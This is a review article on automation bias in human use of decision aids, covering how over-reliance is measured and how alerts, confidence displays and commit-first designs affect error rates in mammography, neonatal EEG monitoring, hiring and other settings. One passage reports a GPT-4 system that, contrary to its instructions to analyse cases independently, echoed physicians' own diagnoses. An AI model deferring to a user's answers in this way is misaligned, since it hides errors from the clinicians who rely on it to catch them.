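# Design features that reduce automation bias: alerts that prompt a closer look at raw data, and explanations of machine output

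## What is automation bias and how is it measured?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output instead of checking for oneself, which leads to errors. Researchers first studied it in aviation, where pilots use autopilots and warning systems, and later in hospitals, where software analyzes images, interprets heart tracings and recommends drugs. Designers have tried to reduce it by adding alerts that prompt another look at the underlying image, explanations of how the software reached its answer, and confidence scores. Judging whether these features work requires knowing what counts as automation bias, and researchers do not all measure the same thing.

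Spelling checkers give everyday examples of automation bias. A writer may accept a wrong replacement for an unusual word, or send a letter with "form" in place of "from" because the checker did not underline it. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article in a patient-safety magazine, describes a hospital case involving Dilantin, a drug for seizures. A pharmacy worker accepted diltiazem, a heart drug whose name begins with the same three letters, as the correct entry in the ordering system. A nurse later noticed that the dispensing cabinet's screen disagreed with a handwritten entry on the medication record, but trusted the screen.

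### Commission, omission and computer-aided detection

Automation bias is people's use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes this standard definition from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues. The bias leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong machine output, as the pharmacy worker and the nurse did. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, as with the unmarked "form".

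Errors of commission and omission both occur in medicine. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease consultation, cites a study of heart tracings that a computer misread as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% they gave unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. As an example of omission, *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, a legal paper on automated decisions, describes doctors who took the lack of a computer prompt on an ambiguous mammogram as a reason not to call the patient back.

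Whether omission or commission errors are more common seems to depend on the task. *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012), a doctoral thesis built around a review of 74 studies, reports one aviation experiment with omission errors in 55% of opportunities and no commission errors. It also reports two experiments by another team in which commission errors were more common.

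Two related terms, compliance and reliance, describe behaviour, whether or not it leads to error. Compliance means acting when the machine signals that something needs attention. Reliance, in its narrow sense, means holding back when the machine signals that all is well. A person can show a good deal of one and little of the other. For example, a nurse may ignore most alarms and still never check a patient whose monitor is quiet. Most recent work on AI advice uses "reliance" more loosely, for any acceptance of machine output, and "over-reliance" for accepting output that is wrong. These looser terms also refer to behaviour rather than stated trust. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that a person may distrust a system and still have to use it, or trust it highly without ever having assessed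 its advice.

Much of the medical evidence concerns computer-aided detection, in which software searches an image, often a mammogram or colonoscopy video, and marks places that may be abnormal. The doctor then inspects each mark and decides what it means. The software can mark healthy tissue, a false alert that can lead to a commission error, or miss a real abnormality, which can lead to an omission error. Researchers therefore report both the sensitivity, or detection rate, of doctors using the software, which is the share of real abnormalities they find, and their specificity, which is the share of healthy cases they correctly judge to be healthy.

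### Comparing wrong advice with no advice

Measuring over-reliance by counting how often people agree with wrong output overstates the machine's influence, because some of them would have made the same mistake alone. In one experiment that Goddard analysed, participants read heart tracings with or without a computer's interpretation. When the interpretation was wrong, 55 of 63 judgements by participants who saw it contained the corresponding error, as did 40 of 57 judgements by participants who never saw it.

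The effect of wrong machine advice can be isolated by subtracting the rate of errors people make without the machine. Goddard pooled four health-care studies that allowed this comparison. People gave the wrong answer in 231 of 427 decisions (54%) with wrong advice and in 172 of 407 (42%) without it. The pooled estimate was a 26% higher risk of a wrong decision with wrong advice (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). Three of the studies concerned heart tracings. The fourth compared checks of computer-generated drug orders with checks of handwritten ones, which is not quite the same comparison, but its result was in the same direction.

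The same comparison can measure omission errors. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The drop is large, but the study had only ten readers, and the researchers had included AI errors in nearly half the cases. Diagnostic Imaging (2026), a trade publication, reports 14 missed cancers and 14 false alerts among the 60 cases.

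### Counting reversed judgements

Another measure compares a person's answers before and after seeing the machine's output. Researchers count the correct first answers that become wrong after wrong advice. Goddard calls such a change a "negative consultation" and considers it the clearest measure of automation bias because it excludes people who were wrong to begin with. In four studies of text-based diagnostic and reference systems, negative consultations made up 6% to 11% of cases, but improvements usually outnumbered them. In one of the four, using the system raised the share of correct answers from 29% to 50%, even though clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one in 7% of cases.

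A recent pathology experiment shows how automation bias can be counted and how much the result depends on the details of the method. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. The estimate matters because a common genetic test may miss a mutation if fewer than 25% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells. Each participant judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, judged them again with an AI estimate on the screen. The researchers scored an answer as correct if it fell on the right side of the 25% line. In 38 of the 560 assisted assessments (about 7%), participants changed a correct answer to a wrong one in line with a wrong AI estimate. In another 29, they changed a wrong answer to a correct one in line with a correct AI estimate.

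The 7% is a share of all assisted assessments, including those in which the AI was right and this error could not occur, so participants must have given way more than 7% of the time when the AI was wrong. However, some of the 38 reversals may reflect ordinary variation near the threshold, because estimates of this kind vary a good deal from one reading to the next, and no group read the images twice without the AI to measure that variation. On average, participants' estimates were closer to the truth with the AI than without it, so the balance of 38 against 29 does not mean that the AI did harm overall.

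The number of harmful reversals also doesn't measure how far a judgement moved. Rosbach and colleagues showed half of the images in each round with a ten-second countdown. They found 19 harmful reversals with the countdown and 19 without it, but the reversed estimates missed the true value by about 28 percentage points with the countdown and about 19 without it.

For numerical answers like these, researchers often calculate the weight of advice:

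weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A pathologist who first says 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has moved halfway to the AI's estimate, which is a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the advice changed nothing, and 1 means full adoption. For yes-or-no answers, the nearest equivalent is the switch fraction, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how often people change their first answer to adopt the AI's. Neither measure accounts for the quality of the advice, so someone who moves halfway towards every suggestion scores 0.5 even if the suggestions are useless.

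Studies define "over-reliance" differently. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only people who were right at first, received wrong advice and changed their answer. An older definition, which Raees and Papangelis found in 10 of the 22 experiments they reviewed, also includes people who were wrong beforehand, received wrong advice and stayed wrong. One experiment can therefore report a much higher over-reliance rate than another even when people behaved identically in both. Twenty of the 22 experiments used lay participants, so it is unclear how well the figures apply to professionals.

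### Why fewer acceptances do not show improvement

Advice can be right or wrong, and a person can accept or reject it. The percentages in the table come from *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), which analysed ten datasets from medicine, misinformation detection and other fields. The percentages cover cases where a person's own judgement differed from the AI's.

| | Advice right | Advice wrong |
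|---|---|---|
| Person accepts | Correct acceptance (34%) | Over-reliance (20%) |
| Person rejects | Under-reliance (66%) | Correct rejection (80%) |

Two separate quantities lie behind these four cells. Discrimination is how well a person tells right advice from wrong. The general leaning is how readily the person accepts advice of any quality. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people pick out signals from noise, gives a formula for each. Let H be the share of right advice that people accept and F the share of wrong advice that they accept, and let z convert a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Then:

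discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

leaning: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A d′ of zero means people accept right and wrong advice equally often. A positive c means they tend to reject advice, and a negative c means they tend to accept it. With H at 34% and F at 20%, d′ is about 0.4 and c is about 0.6. These people were only slightly able to tell right advice from wrong, and they tended to prefer their own opinion.

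A design feature that reduces over-reliance might work on either quantity, but only better discrimination means that people are catching the machine's mistakes. Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases at the average rates that Berger and colleagues report. The AI disagrees with the person in about 340 cases, and is right in about 210 of them and wrong in about 130. People accept 71 of the 210 right suggestions and reject 104 of the 130 wrong ones, so they answer 175 of the 340 cases correctly. If a warning then made them half as willing to accept advice of either kind, over-reliance would drop from 26 cases to 13, which would look like a success in any study that reported only this number. Correct answers would also drop, from 175 to about 153.

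Accepting every suggestion would have produced 210 correct answers, more than either. This doesn't make blind acceptance a good policy, because a count of correct answers treats a missed cancer and an unnecessary follow-up as equal mistakes. But it does show that a lower acceptance rate, or even a lower rate of over-reliance, is weak evidence of improvement unless we also know how often people accepted good advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes the same separation using payoffs. It compares people with an ideally rational decision-maker doing the same task, and divides their shortfall into a part due to following the AI too often or too seldom and a part due to not distinguishing the cases where they should follow it from those where they shouldn't.

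### How large the effect can be

Unlike the people in those ten datasets, who mostly resisted wrong advice, radiologists in a much-cited experiment often followed it. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested grade that they believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were all correct in the first ten cases, a training set, but wrong in 12 of the next 40.

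| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades, right suggestion | Correct grades, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced group still lost almost 37 percentage points. The inexperienced radiologists were also significantly more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that made the mammogram look more serious than it was.

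These gaps are among the largest in the literature, but there are good reasons not to assume they would be the same in the clinic. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves instead of using an AI, so they chose where the supposed system would fail. A working program's mistakes may be easier or harder for a radiologist to spot. Sánchez adds that 12 errors in 40 cases far exceeds the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that nothing was at stake for a patient. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers also acknowledged that they had no readings without the supposed AI to compare with. The fall from 82% to 46% therefore combines the effect of the suggestions with any mistakes the radiologists would have made on those mammograms anyway. The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists at every level of experience, but not how often this happens in routine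 screening.

The effect may not be specific to machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

### What the 2012 review found about design

Goddard screened 13,821 papers and included 74 studies in the review. About thirty came from health care, 14 of them on computer-aided detection, and slightly fewer came from aviation. All predate current AI. Few set out to test how wrong advice affects decisions; they usually reported the effect while studying another question. They also rarely stated how accurate the aid was, which is a serious gap because people tend to watch a highly reliable aid less closely.

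The review nevertheless identified several design features that seemed to affect automation bias. In a study of a diagnostic system, wrong advice changed more decisions when the screen displayed it prominently. People relied on an aid more appropriately when it gave an updated confidence level with each piece of advice instead of one fixed figure for the whole system. The results of another study favoured giving people information rather than recommendations. People given only information must still work out what to do, whereas under time pressure they may simply obey a command. The review also linked less bias to showing less detail on screen and to users having some knowledge of how the aid produces its advice.

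Most of these findings rest on a single study each, so they are better treated as ideas to test than as established rules. Some also fit poorly with related results. For instance, moving a monitoring task to the centre of the screen did not affect how well people monitored an automated system.

Several studies in the review found no automation bias, even though people had ample opportunity to show it when the machine made errors. Goddard's two explanations are that the software's false alerts generally fell on different things from those that mislead human observers, which made them fairly easy to disregard, and that alerts prompted pilots to examine the raw data more closely.

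## How does an alert send people back to the raw data?

An alert can help people catch errors if it makes them look again at the raw data (the image, signal, reading or document that the software analysed). Goddard suggested that this was one reason some pilots showed no automation bias. Whether people look again properly depends on the alert's content, its timing and how easily they can check it.

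In computer-aided detection, the software scores how suspicious each area of an image looks and marks the areas that score above a threshold. The radiologist inspects the marked areas on a mammogram, then decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. In patient monitoring, an alert marks a time rather than a place, and the nurse who hears it checks the patient's pulse and blood pressure.

### Why "look here" leaves more to the person than "this is cancer"

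When an alert only marks a spot on an image, the radiologist still has to examine the marked tissue to decide about the woman. If the alert gives a label such as "cancer", a hurried radiologist can adopt it without looking closely at anything. A radiologist who recognises marked tissue as healthy can also dismiss the mark in a few seconds, whereas one who receives a wrong diagnosis has to overrule it.

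Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, discuss a mammography program whose designers intended its marks only as alerts, with no diagnostic value, so a reader who had decided to recall a woman before seeing the marks was not supposed to reverse that decision afterwards. By contrast, pilots who receive a message from TCAS, a system that warns of mid-air collisions, have strict instructions to treat it as genuine and respond immediately.

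Even a pure alert carries some diagnostic information, whether or not its designers intend it to. Suppose that 6 in 1,000 women have cancer, and that software marks 90% of the mammograms with cancer and 10% of those without. A marked mammogram has about a 5% chance of showing cancer, and an unmarked one less than 0.1%. A reader who learns this from experience has a sensible reason to search unmarked images less thoroughly, and will then miss some of the cancers that the software missed. Alberdi and colleagues call this "normative reliance", because it can result from rational use of the evidence. They also describe a subtler effect on borderline cases. A reader working alone might recall a woman as a precaution, but a reader who expects marks may wait to see whether one appears, and decide not to recall her if none does.

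### Choosing the threshold

A lower threshold produces more alerts on real targets and more false alerts. Decision theory gives a starting point for choosing it. Let p be the probability that a place contains a real target, B the benefit of an alert on a real target, and C the cost of a needless look. An alert is worthwhile when:

p × B > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C / (B + C)

If the benefit of alerting someone to a real target (B) is 99 times the harm of a false alert (C), the software should mark anything with more than a 1% chance of being a target. B and C are hard to estimate. An alert on a tumour the radiologist has already seen brings no benefit, so B depends on how often the person would miss the target without the alert but recognise it on a second look.

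C can grow with the number of alerts. Alberdi and colleagues point out that false alerts take time and attention, which can keep people from finishing their search of the rest of the data. A more sensitive program can therefore cause omission errors even on cases where its output is correct. Because a screening service can recall only a limited number of women, readers who receive many alerts may also become stricter about which suspicious features they act on.

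A threshold that works in one place may not work in another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a trial run of Google's mammography software on 9,266 cases at 12 sites, without affecting care. The data there differed enough from earlier data that the threshold needed recalibrating.

### Timing and placement

An emergency alarm must be immediate, but software that marks areas of an image can show the marks either during or after a person's reading. Although showing them during the reading saves time, readers may move from mark to mark instead of searching the whole image. If the marks appear afterward, they prompt the reader to look again at an image already searched unaided. This takes longer and only partly protects against automation bias, because a reader who knows that marks are coming may hurry through the first reading.

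A mark on a specific location is quick to check, but it gives the reader no reason to look elsewhere. A flag on the whole case prompts a complete new search, which takes longer. If the reader finds nothing, they may not know whether the software was wrong or the target is hard to see. Some designs fall between the two. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested software that analyzed dog X-rays and put a red triangle beside the name of each finding it classified as present, so the radiologist knew what to look for but had to work out where it was.

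The raw data should also be easy to reach from the alert. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) examined this in a personnel selection experiment using a dashboard whose opening screen rated ten job applicants. One click opened details of an applicant's education, experience and personality, and another opened a transcript of the applicant's conversation with a chatbot. The 93 participants, mostly psychology students, chose the best five applicants for each of two jobs. For each job, the software had overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one whose academic title it did not recognise. Participants could discover these errors only by leaving the opening screen.

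Participants who spent more time on the applicants' details chose better applicants, with correlations of 0.39 and 0.35 in the two tasks. This does not prove that checking improved their choices, since conscientious people might both check more and choose better. The researchers also varied the opening screen, showing some participants a single matching score and others separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. They expected the single score to discourage checking, but participants who saw it did not examine the details significantly less or choose worse applicants. They did leave the opening screen sooner, after 106 seconds on average in the first task, compared with 181 for those who saw separate ratings.

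In the first task, participants who read a warning that the software could make mistakes visited about 15 detailed pages on average, compared with 8 in the control group. They also rated their decisions more highly, although their choices were not significantly better. The task may have been too easy to reveal an improvement, because every group averaged more than four correct choices out of five.

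### Asking for a reason

A system can also require people to record a reason before they dismiss an alert, in the hope that they will look at the data to find one. Kupfer and colleagues provide indirect evidence that this may not work. They told another group that they were responsible for the selection decision and would be questioned about their reasoning afterwards. These participants did not check significantly more than the control group.

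Requiring people to give a reason when they dismiss an alert might have a stronger effect than telling them they will be questioned later. But it would make each false alert take longer to handle. If only dismissal requires a reason, accepting an alert also becomes the easier choice. People might then accept more alerts, both correct and false, without getting better at telling them apart.

### Deciding before seeing the machine's output

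Under commit-first order, a person records a judgement before seeing the machine's output. This is mainly meant to reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number or opinion one encounters. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, describe the usual order in public administration, where the software gives its assessment first and an official then confirms or changes it. Officials in Catalonia who use RisCanvi, a program that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, disagree with it only 3.2% of the time. They may often have good reasons to agree, but this procedure leaves no record of what they would have decided alone.

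Early experiments gave mixed support for having people commit to their own judgment before they see the machine's. In a 2019 study by Green and Chen, which Agudo and colleagues summarise, people estimated the risk that defendants would miss a court date or be arrested before trial. They were most accurate when they made an estimate before seeing the algorithm's. Fogliato and colleagues call the gain marginal and report that they found no difference in an earlier experiment of their own with a similar design.

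*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested commit-first order as one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt people's quick acceptance of advice. In the other two, participants waited 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion or had to click a button to see it. The 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and picked a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. When it was wrong, participants in the forcing designs chose its ingredient 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

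The forcing designs were a limited improvement over immediate suggestions. When the AI was wrong, people identified the right ingredient 27% of the time with the forcing designs, 8% with immediate suggestions and 49% with no AI. Across all questions, accuracy was almost the same with the forcing designs (57%) as with immediate suggestions (56%). These figures imply that the forcing designs lowered accuracy when the AI was right, from roughly 72% to 67%. Participants also found the forcing designs more complex. Agudo and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence for deciding first, but the result pools all three designs, and Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among them.

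Experts may respond differently from online volunteers. Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays. Some saw the AI's output with the image, and others saw it after recording a provisional diagnosis. Those who decided first agreed with the AI less often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and they rarely changed their diagnoses. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Deciding first seems to have made these radiologists less willing to accept advice in general, without helping them identify bad advice. This reluctance was a disadvantage because the AI was more accurate than the radiologists. However, the radiologists who saw its output from the start gained only slightly in accuracy, because they also adopted some of its errors.

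Agudo and colleagues found that the benefit of making a judgement before seeing advice can disappear once people see wrong advice. In their first experiment, 150 people read witness statements and rated a defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A supposed AI system gave a rating that matched the evidence in two cases and contradicted it in a third. Each participant judged every case twice, once with the AI's rating on the screen and once without it, and the order varied between participants. The table gives the share of correct judgements in the case where the AI was wrong.

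| Order | AI's rating not on screen | AI's rating on screen |
|---|---|---|
| Person judges first | 66% | 43% |
| AI's rating comes first | 37% | 34% |

The people who judged first were much more accurate until they saw the AI's wrong rating. After that, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant. Of the 74 people who judged first, only 10 adopted the AI's rating, but another 32 settled on "medium", which the researchers counted as incorrect. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had a similar result. When the AI's ratings were on the screen, 31% of those who judged first and 30% of the others were correct in all three cases where the AI was wrong.

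An organisation that records the first judgement could still use it. Agudo and colleagues suggest having another person or a committee examine disagreements between the human and the AI, instead of leaving the final decision to someone who has just seen the AI's answer.

### Newer tests of commit-first order

Research since 2025 has not settled the matter. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 US physicians to consult a customised version of GPT-4, now an old language model, either from the start of a case or after recording their own answers. Physicians who answered first scored 75% before seeing the AI's output and 82% afterwards. Those who consulted the AI from the start scored 85%, which was not significantly different from 82%, but they did better by 8.9 percentage points on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored close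 to 90%, so the trial mostly tested whether physicians would use good advice and provides little evidence about whether they would catch bad advice.

The trial also showed that a language model can anchor on a person's judgement. Physicians in the commit-first group pasted their answers into the system with the case. Its instructions required it to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but it did not reliably do so. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's output included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of the commit-first cases, compared with 3% when the AI worked without a physician's answers. An AI that repeats a physician's diagnoses is unlikely to expose a mistake in them. Developers could avoid this problem by having the model analyse the case before it receives the physician's answers.

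Two papers suggest that the effect of order depends on the setting. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of user reviews influenced people most when they appeared before the reviews, and much less when people had already read the reviews. Examining the raw data first may therefore offer some protection against this influence. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment on psychiatric assessments of violence risk in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 participants, particularly among those with little inclination for effortful thinking.

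### Extra time and wrong first judgements

Having people record their own answer before they see the machine's does not always take longer. Fogliato and colleagues found no increase in reading time. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered first took an average of 57 seconds longer per case, which was not a significant difference. When the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions, the difference rose to 92 seconds, or about 15%, and was significant. Alberdi and colleagues warn that recording a provisional decision could add to time pressure and so make people search less thoroughly, which is the problem the procedure is meant to solve.

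The more serious risk is that people will defend a wrong first judgement. Fogliato and colleagues cite research showing that people favour evidence for what they already believe, and that they regret reversing a decision more than keeping it, even when the reversal improves the result. The veterinary radiologists' reluctance to revise their diagnoses is consistent with this. Having people commit to an answer before they see the machine's may therefore anchor them on their own answer instead of the machine's. Which anchor does more harm depends on whether the person or the machine is more often right when they disagree.

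### Showing an alert only when the person and the software disagree

In one arrangement, the person still judges each case first, and an alert appears only if they judge it normal and the software's result strongly contradicts that judgment. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* simulated a version of this on past mammograms. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) then studied it in German clinics, using software from Vara, which employs some of the researchers.

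Vara's software gives each mammogram a score from 0 to 1, which the radiologist does not see. The software shows an alert only if the radiologist judges the mammogram normal but the score is above a threshold. It also marks the suspicious area, and the radiologist must look again and either accept or reject the suggestion. The designers set the threshold so that about 1.5% of mammograms would exceed it.

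Of the 260,739 women in the AI group, 3,959 had mammograms that scored above the threshold, but an alert appeared for only 2,233. For the rest, the radiologist had already judged the mammogram suspicious, so an alert would have added little. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. They spent a median of 99 seconds on mammograms that scored above the threshold, compared with 30 seconds on those that the software had not classified either way.

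These radiologists changed their minds in nearly half of the cases where an alert appeared, far more readily than the veterinary radiologists who decided first. The alerts were rare and marked a specific place, which may have encouraged a careful second look. Changing a judgement was also relatively easy, because a suspicious reading sent the mammogram to a meeting of radiologists before anyone recalled the woman. None of the experiments here tested these explanations separately.

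The arrangement also gives radiologists some information before they start reading. The software labels mammograms "normal" in the work list when it rates cancer as very unlikely, which it did for 59% of the women in the AI group. A radiologist who sees no label knows that the software has not ruled out cancer. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the label may exploit automation bias, because it could make radiologists less likely to recall healthy women. It could also make them less likely to notice a cancer that the software missed, although radiologists did find 20 cancers in mammograms labelled "normal".

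The alerts can prompt a second look when a radiologist has missed a cancer, but not when a radiologist has judged healthy tissue suspicious. It is also unclear how often radiologists were right to reject the other 1,156 alerts. Eisemann and colleagues plan to use two to three years of follow-up to find out how many of the women in those cases were later diagnosed with cancer.

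## Do people detect more when alerts prompt a second look?

Alerts can help people find more real targets without reducing automation bias. Suppose that doctors working alone find 70 of 100 growths, including 7 of the 10 that a program fails to mark. With the program, they find 72 of the 90 marked growths but only 4 of the 10 unmarked ones. Their total rises from 70 to 76, although the number of unmarked growths they miss also rises, from 3 to 6.

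Most trials report only the total, and do not compare people with and without alerts on the cases where the software was wrong.

### Seizure alarms for newborn babies

Most seizures in newborns cause little or no visible movement. *Electrographic monitoring for seizure detection in the neonatal unit* (Ryan and Malhotra, 2024) describes a study of 526 seizures in which 34% had outward signs on video and experienced clinicians watching the babies detected only 9%. An electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, can reveal the rest. But reading an EEG takes expertise that most newborn units lack, and hiccups, ventilators or handling the baby can produce patterns that resemble a seizure.

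Pavel, Rennie and colleagues (2020), in *A machine-learning algorithm for neonatal seizure recognition*, tested software that monitors the EEG continuously. They randomly assigned 264 babies in eight hospitals in Ireland, the Netherlands, Sweden and the UK to EEG monitoring with or without the software, and analysed results for 258. The babies had suspected seizures or were at high risk of them, and all had a continuous EEG displayed beside the cot. For the 128 in the algorithm group, a bedside laptop also showed a running estimate of the probability of a seizure. When the estimate passed 0.5, an alarm sounded and a red marker appeared on a compressed version of the recording. Staff could then inspect the marked stretch of the EEG.

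Each hour, staff noted on a form whether they had recognised a seizure. Two experts who did not know which babies had the algorithm later read every recording in full. The researchers accepted a seizure as real only if the experts' markings overlapped by at least 30 seconds. An hour with a real seizure counted as recognised if staff had marked the form or given an antiseizure drug in that hour or the next.

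| | With algorithm | Without algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure hours that staff recognised | 66.0% (177 of 268) | 45.3% (177 of 391) |
| Hours marked on the form that experts did not confirm | 39.3% (97 of 247) | 37.4% (80 of 214) |
| Babies with seizures whom staff recognised | 81.3% (26 of 32) | 89.5% (34 of 38) |
| Babies without seizures whom staff correctly classified | 84.4% (81 of 96) | 89.1% (82 of 92) |

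Staff with the algorithm recognised many more of the hours in which seizures occurred than staff without it, and the share of false detections was similar. They did no better at recognising which babies had seizures. Their results on this were slightly worse, but the differences could easily be due to chance.

The results for hours and babies may differ because a baby counted as recognised if staff recognised just one hour of seizures or gave one dose of an antiseizure drug. These hospitals had experience with EEGs, and their staff did this for most babies without help. The alarms may have been more useful for catching further seizures in babies whom staff already suspected of having them.

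The trial did not show that babies in the algorithm group had less seizure activity, even though catching more seizures should allow faster treatment. The median total was 32 minutes in the algorithm group and 47 minutes in the other group, but the difference was not significant.

The algorithm appeared to help most at weekends, when staff recognised 73.2% of seizure hours with it and 36.7% without it. On weekdays, they recognised 63.5% with it and 46.8% without it. Pavel and colleagues suggest that staff needed the alarms more at weekends because fewer EEG specialists were available. That is plausible, but the researchers had not planned this comparison, and the weekend figures come from only 23 babies with seizures. If a shortage of specialists were the explanation, the benefit might also have been larger at night, but it was about the same as during the day.

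The main result is uncertain too. The gain of 20.8 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 3.6 to 37.1, and is smaller than the 25 points the researchers designed the trial to detect. All the seizure hours came from 70 babies, so a few babies with many seizures could have strongly affected the result. Staff also knew which babies were monitored with the algorithm, and an alarm might have reminded them to fill in the form as well as to check the EEG. The trial counted drug treatment as recognition, which partly allows for incomplete forms.

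The trial provides some indirect evidence about commission errors. In earlier tests at the same threshold, the algorithm gave about 0.04 false alarms an hour. At that rate, it would have given roughly 270 over the 6,747 hours of monitoring in the algorithm group. Staff marked seizures in only 97 hours in which the experts found none. Unless the false alarms were much rarer than before or came in clusters, staff must have dismissed most of them, which is consistent with their checking the EEG.

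Among babies who had no seizures, 10.4% of those with the algorithm received at least one unnecessary antiseizure drug, compared with 4.3% of those without it. Pavel and colleagues conclude that the algorithm did not lead to unnecessary treatment, because the difference was not statistically significant. However, the confidence interval runs from a decrease of 0.3 percentage points to an increase of 13.5, so a substantial increase remains possible.

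There is even less evidence about omission errors. Staff in the algorithm group missed six babies with seizures, and the algorithm had given no alarm for two of them. Both had weak, localised seizures that staff might have missed anyway. To examine this, researchers could run the algorithm on the other group's recordings and check how often staff there recognised seizures that would not have set off an alarm.

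### Alerts on mammograms that radiologists had judged normal

PRAIM, the German breast-screening study by Eisemann and colleagues, is far larger and gives more direct evidence that alerts lead to extra detections. Its 2,233 alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about one for every eleven alerts. Those diagnoses made up 12% of all cancers found in the AI group.

Each of the 204 cancers was diagnosed after a radiologist had judged the mammogram normal and then reconsidered because of an alert. Eisemann and colleagues state that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. This may be slightly too strong, since two radiologists read every mammogram in the German programme and the second might have noticed some of them.

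The study also compared the women in the AI group with 201,079 women whose radiologists did not use the AI. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). With the AI, they also recalled slightly fewer women for further tests (37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3), so the extra cancers did not come from recalling more women.

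This comparison is weaker than a randomised one because radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some used the AI viewer to read mammograms that the AI had labelled "normal", then switched to their usual software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. The researchers corrected for this by giving most weight to mammograms that were about equally likely to be read with or without the AI. Without the correction, the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with the AI and 6.0 without it, so more than half of the estimated gain depends on the correction. Several checks supported the corrected result, including one that looked for a difference where the AI could not have caused any and found almost none.

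Much of the increase in cancers found was in ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, which may never become dangerous, so women may not benefit as much as the increase suggests. With the AI, radiologists found 1.4 of these cases per 1,000 women, compared with 0.8 without it. For invasive cancers the rates were 5.2 and 4.8, a difference that could be due to chance.

Eisemann and colleagues write that their design "limits automation bias", but they did not test this. Their data allow a rough check for omission errors because the software also assessed the comparison group's mammograms. Among mammograms that the software rated normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in the AI group (1.3 per 10,000) and 25 in the smaller comparison group (2.3 per 10,000). Automation bias could produce this pattern if the "normal" label made radiologists less careful. But the numbers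 are small and unadjusted, and radiologists in both groups referred about 5% of these mammograms to a meeting with colleagues, which does not suggest that those using the AI had become less suspicious.

An alternative is to hide the AI's output from the first readers. In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023), two radiologists read each mammogram as usual, and an AI then flagged some cases for another human review. The extra reviews found between 0.7 and 1.6 additional cancers per 1,000 women screened. The first two radiologists could not rely on the AI's opinion of a particular mammogram, though they might still read less carefully if they expected the AI to catch their mistakes.

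### Colonoscopy in randomised trials and everyday practice

Researchers have run more trials of alerts in colonoscopy than in newborn monitoring or breast screening. A doctor called an endoscopist guides a camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining while pulling the camera back out. The alert software draws a box on the live video around anything that looks like a polyp, and the endoscopist decides whether to remove it.

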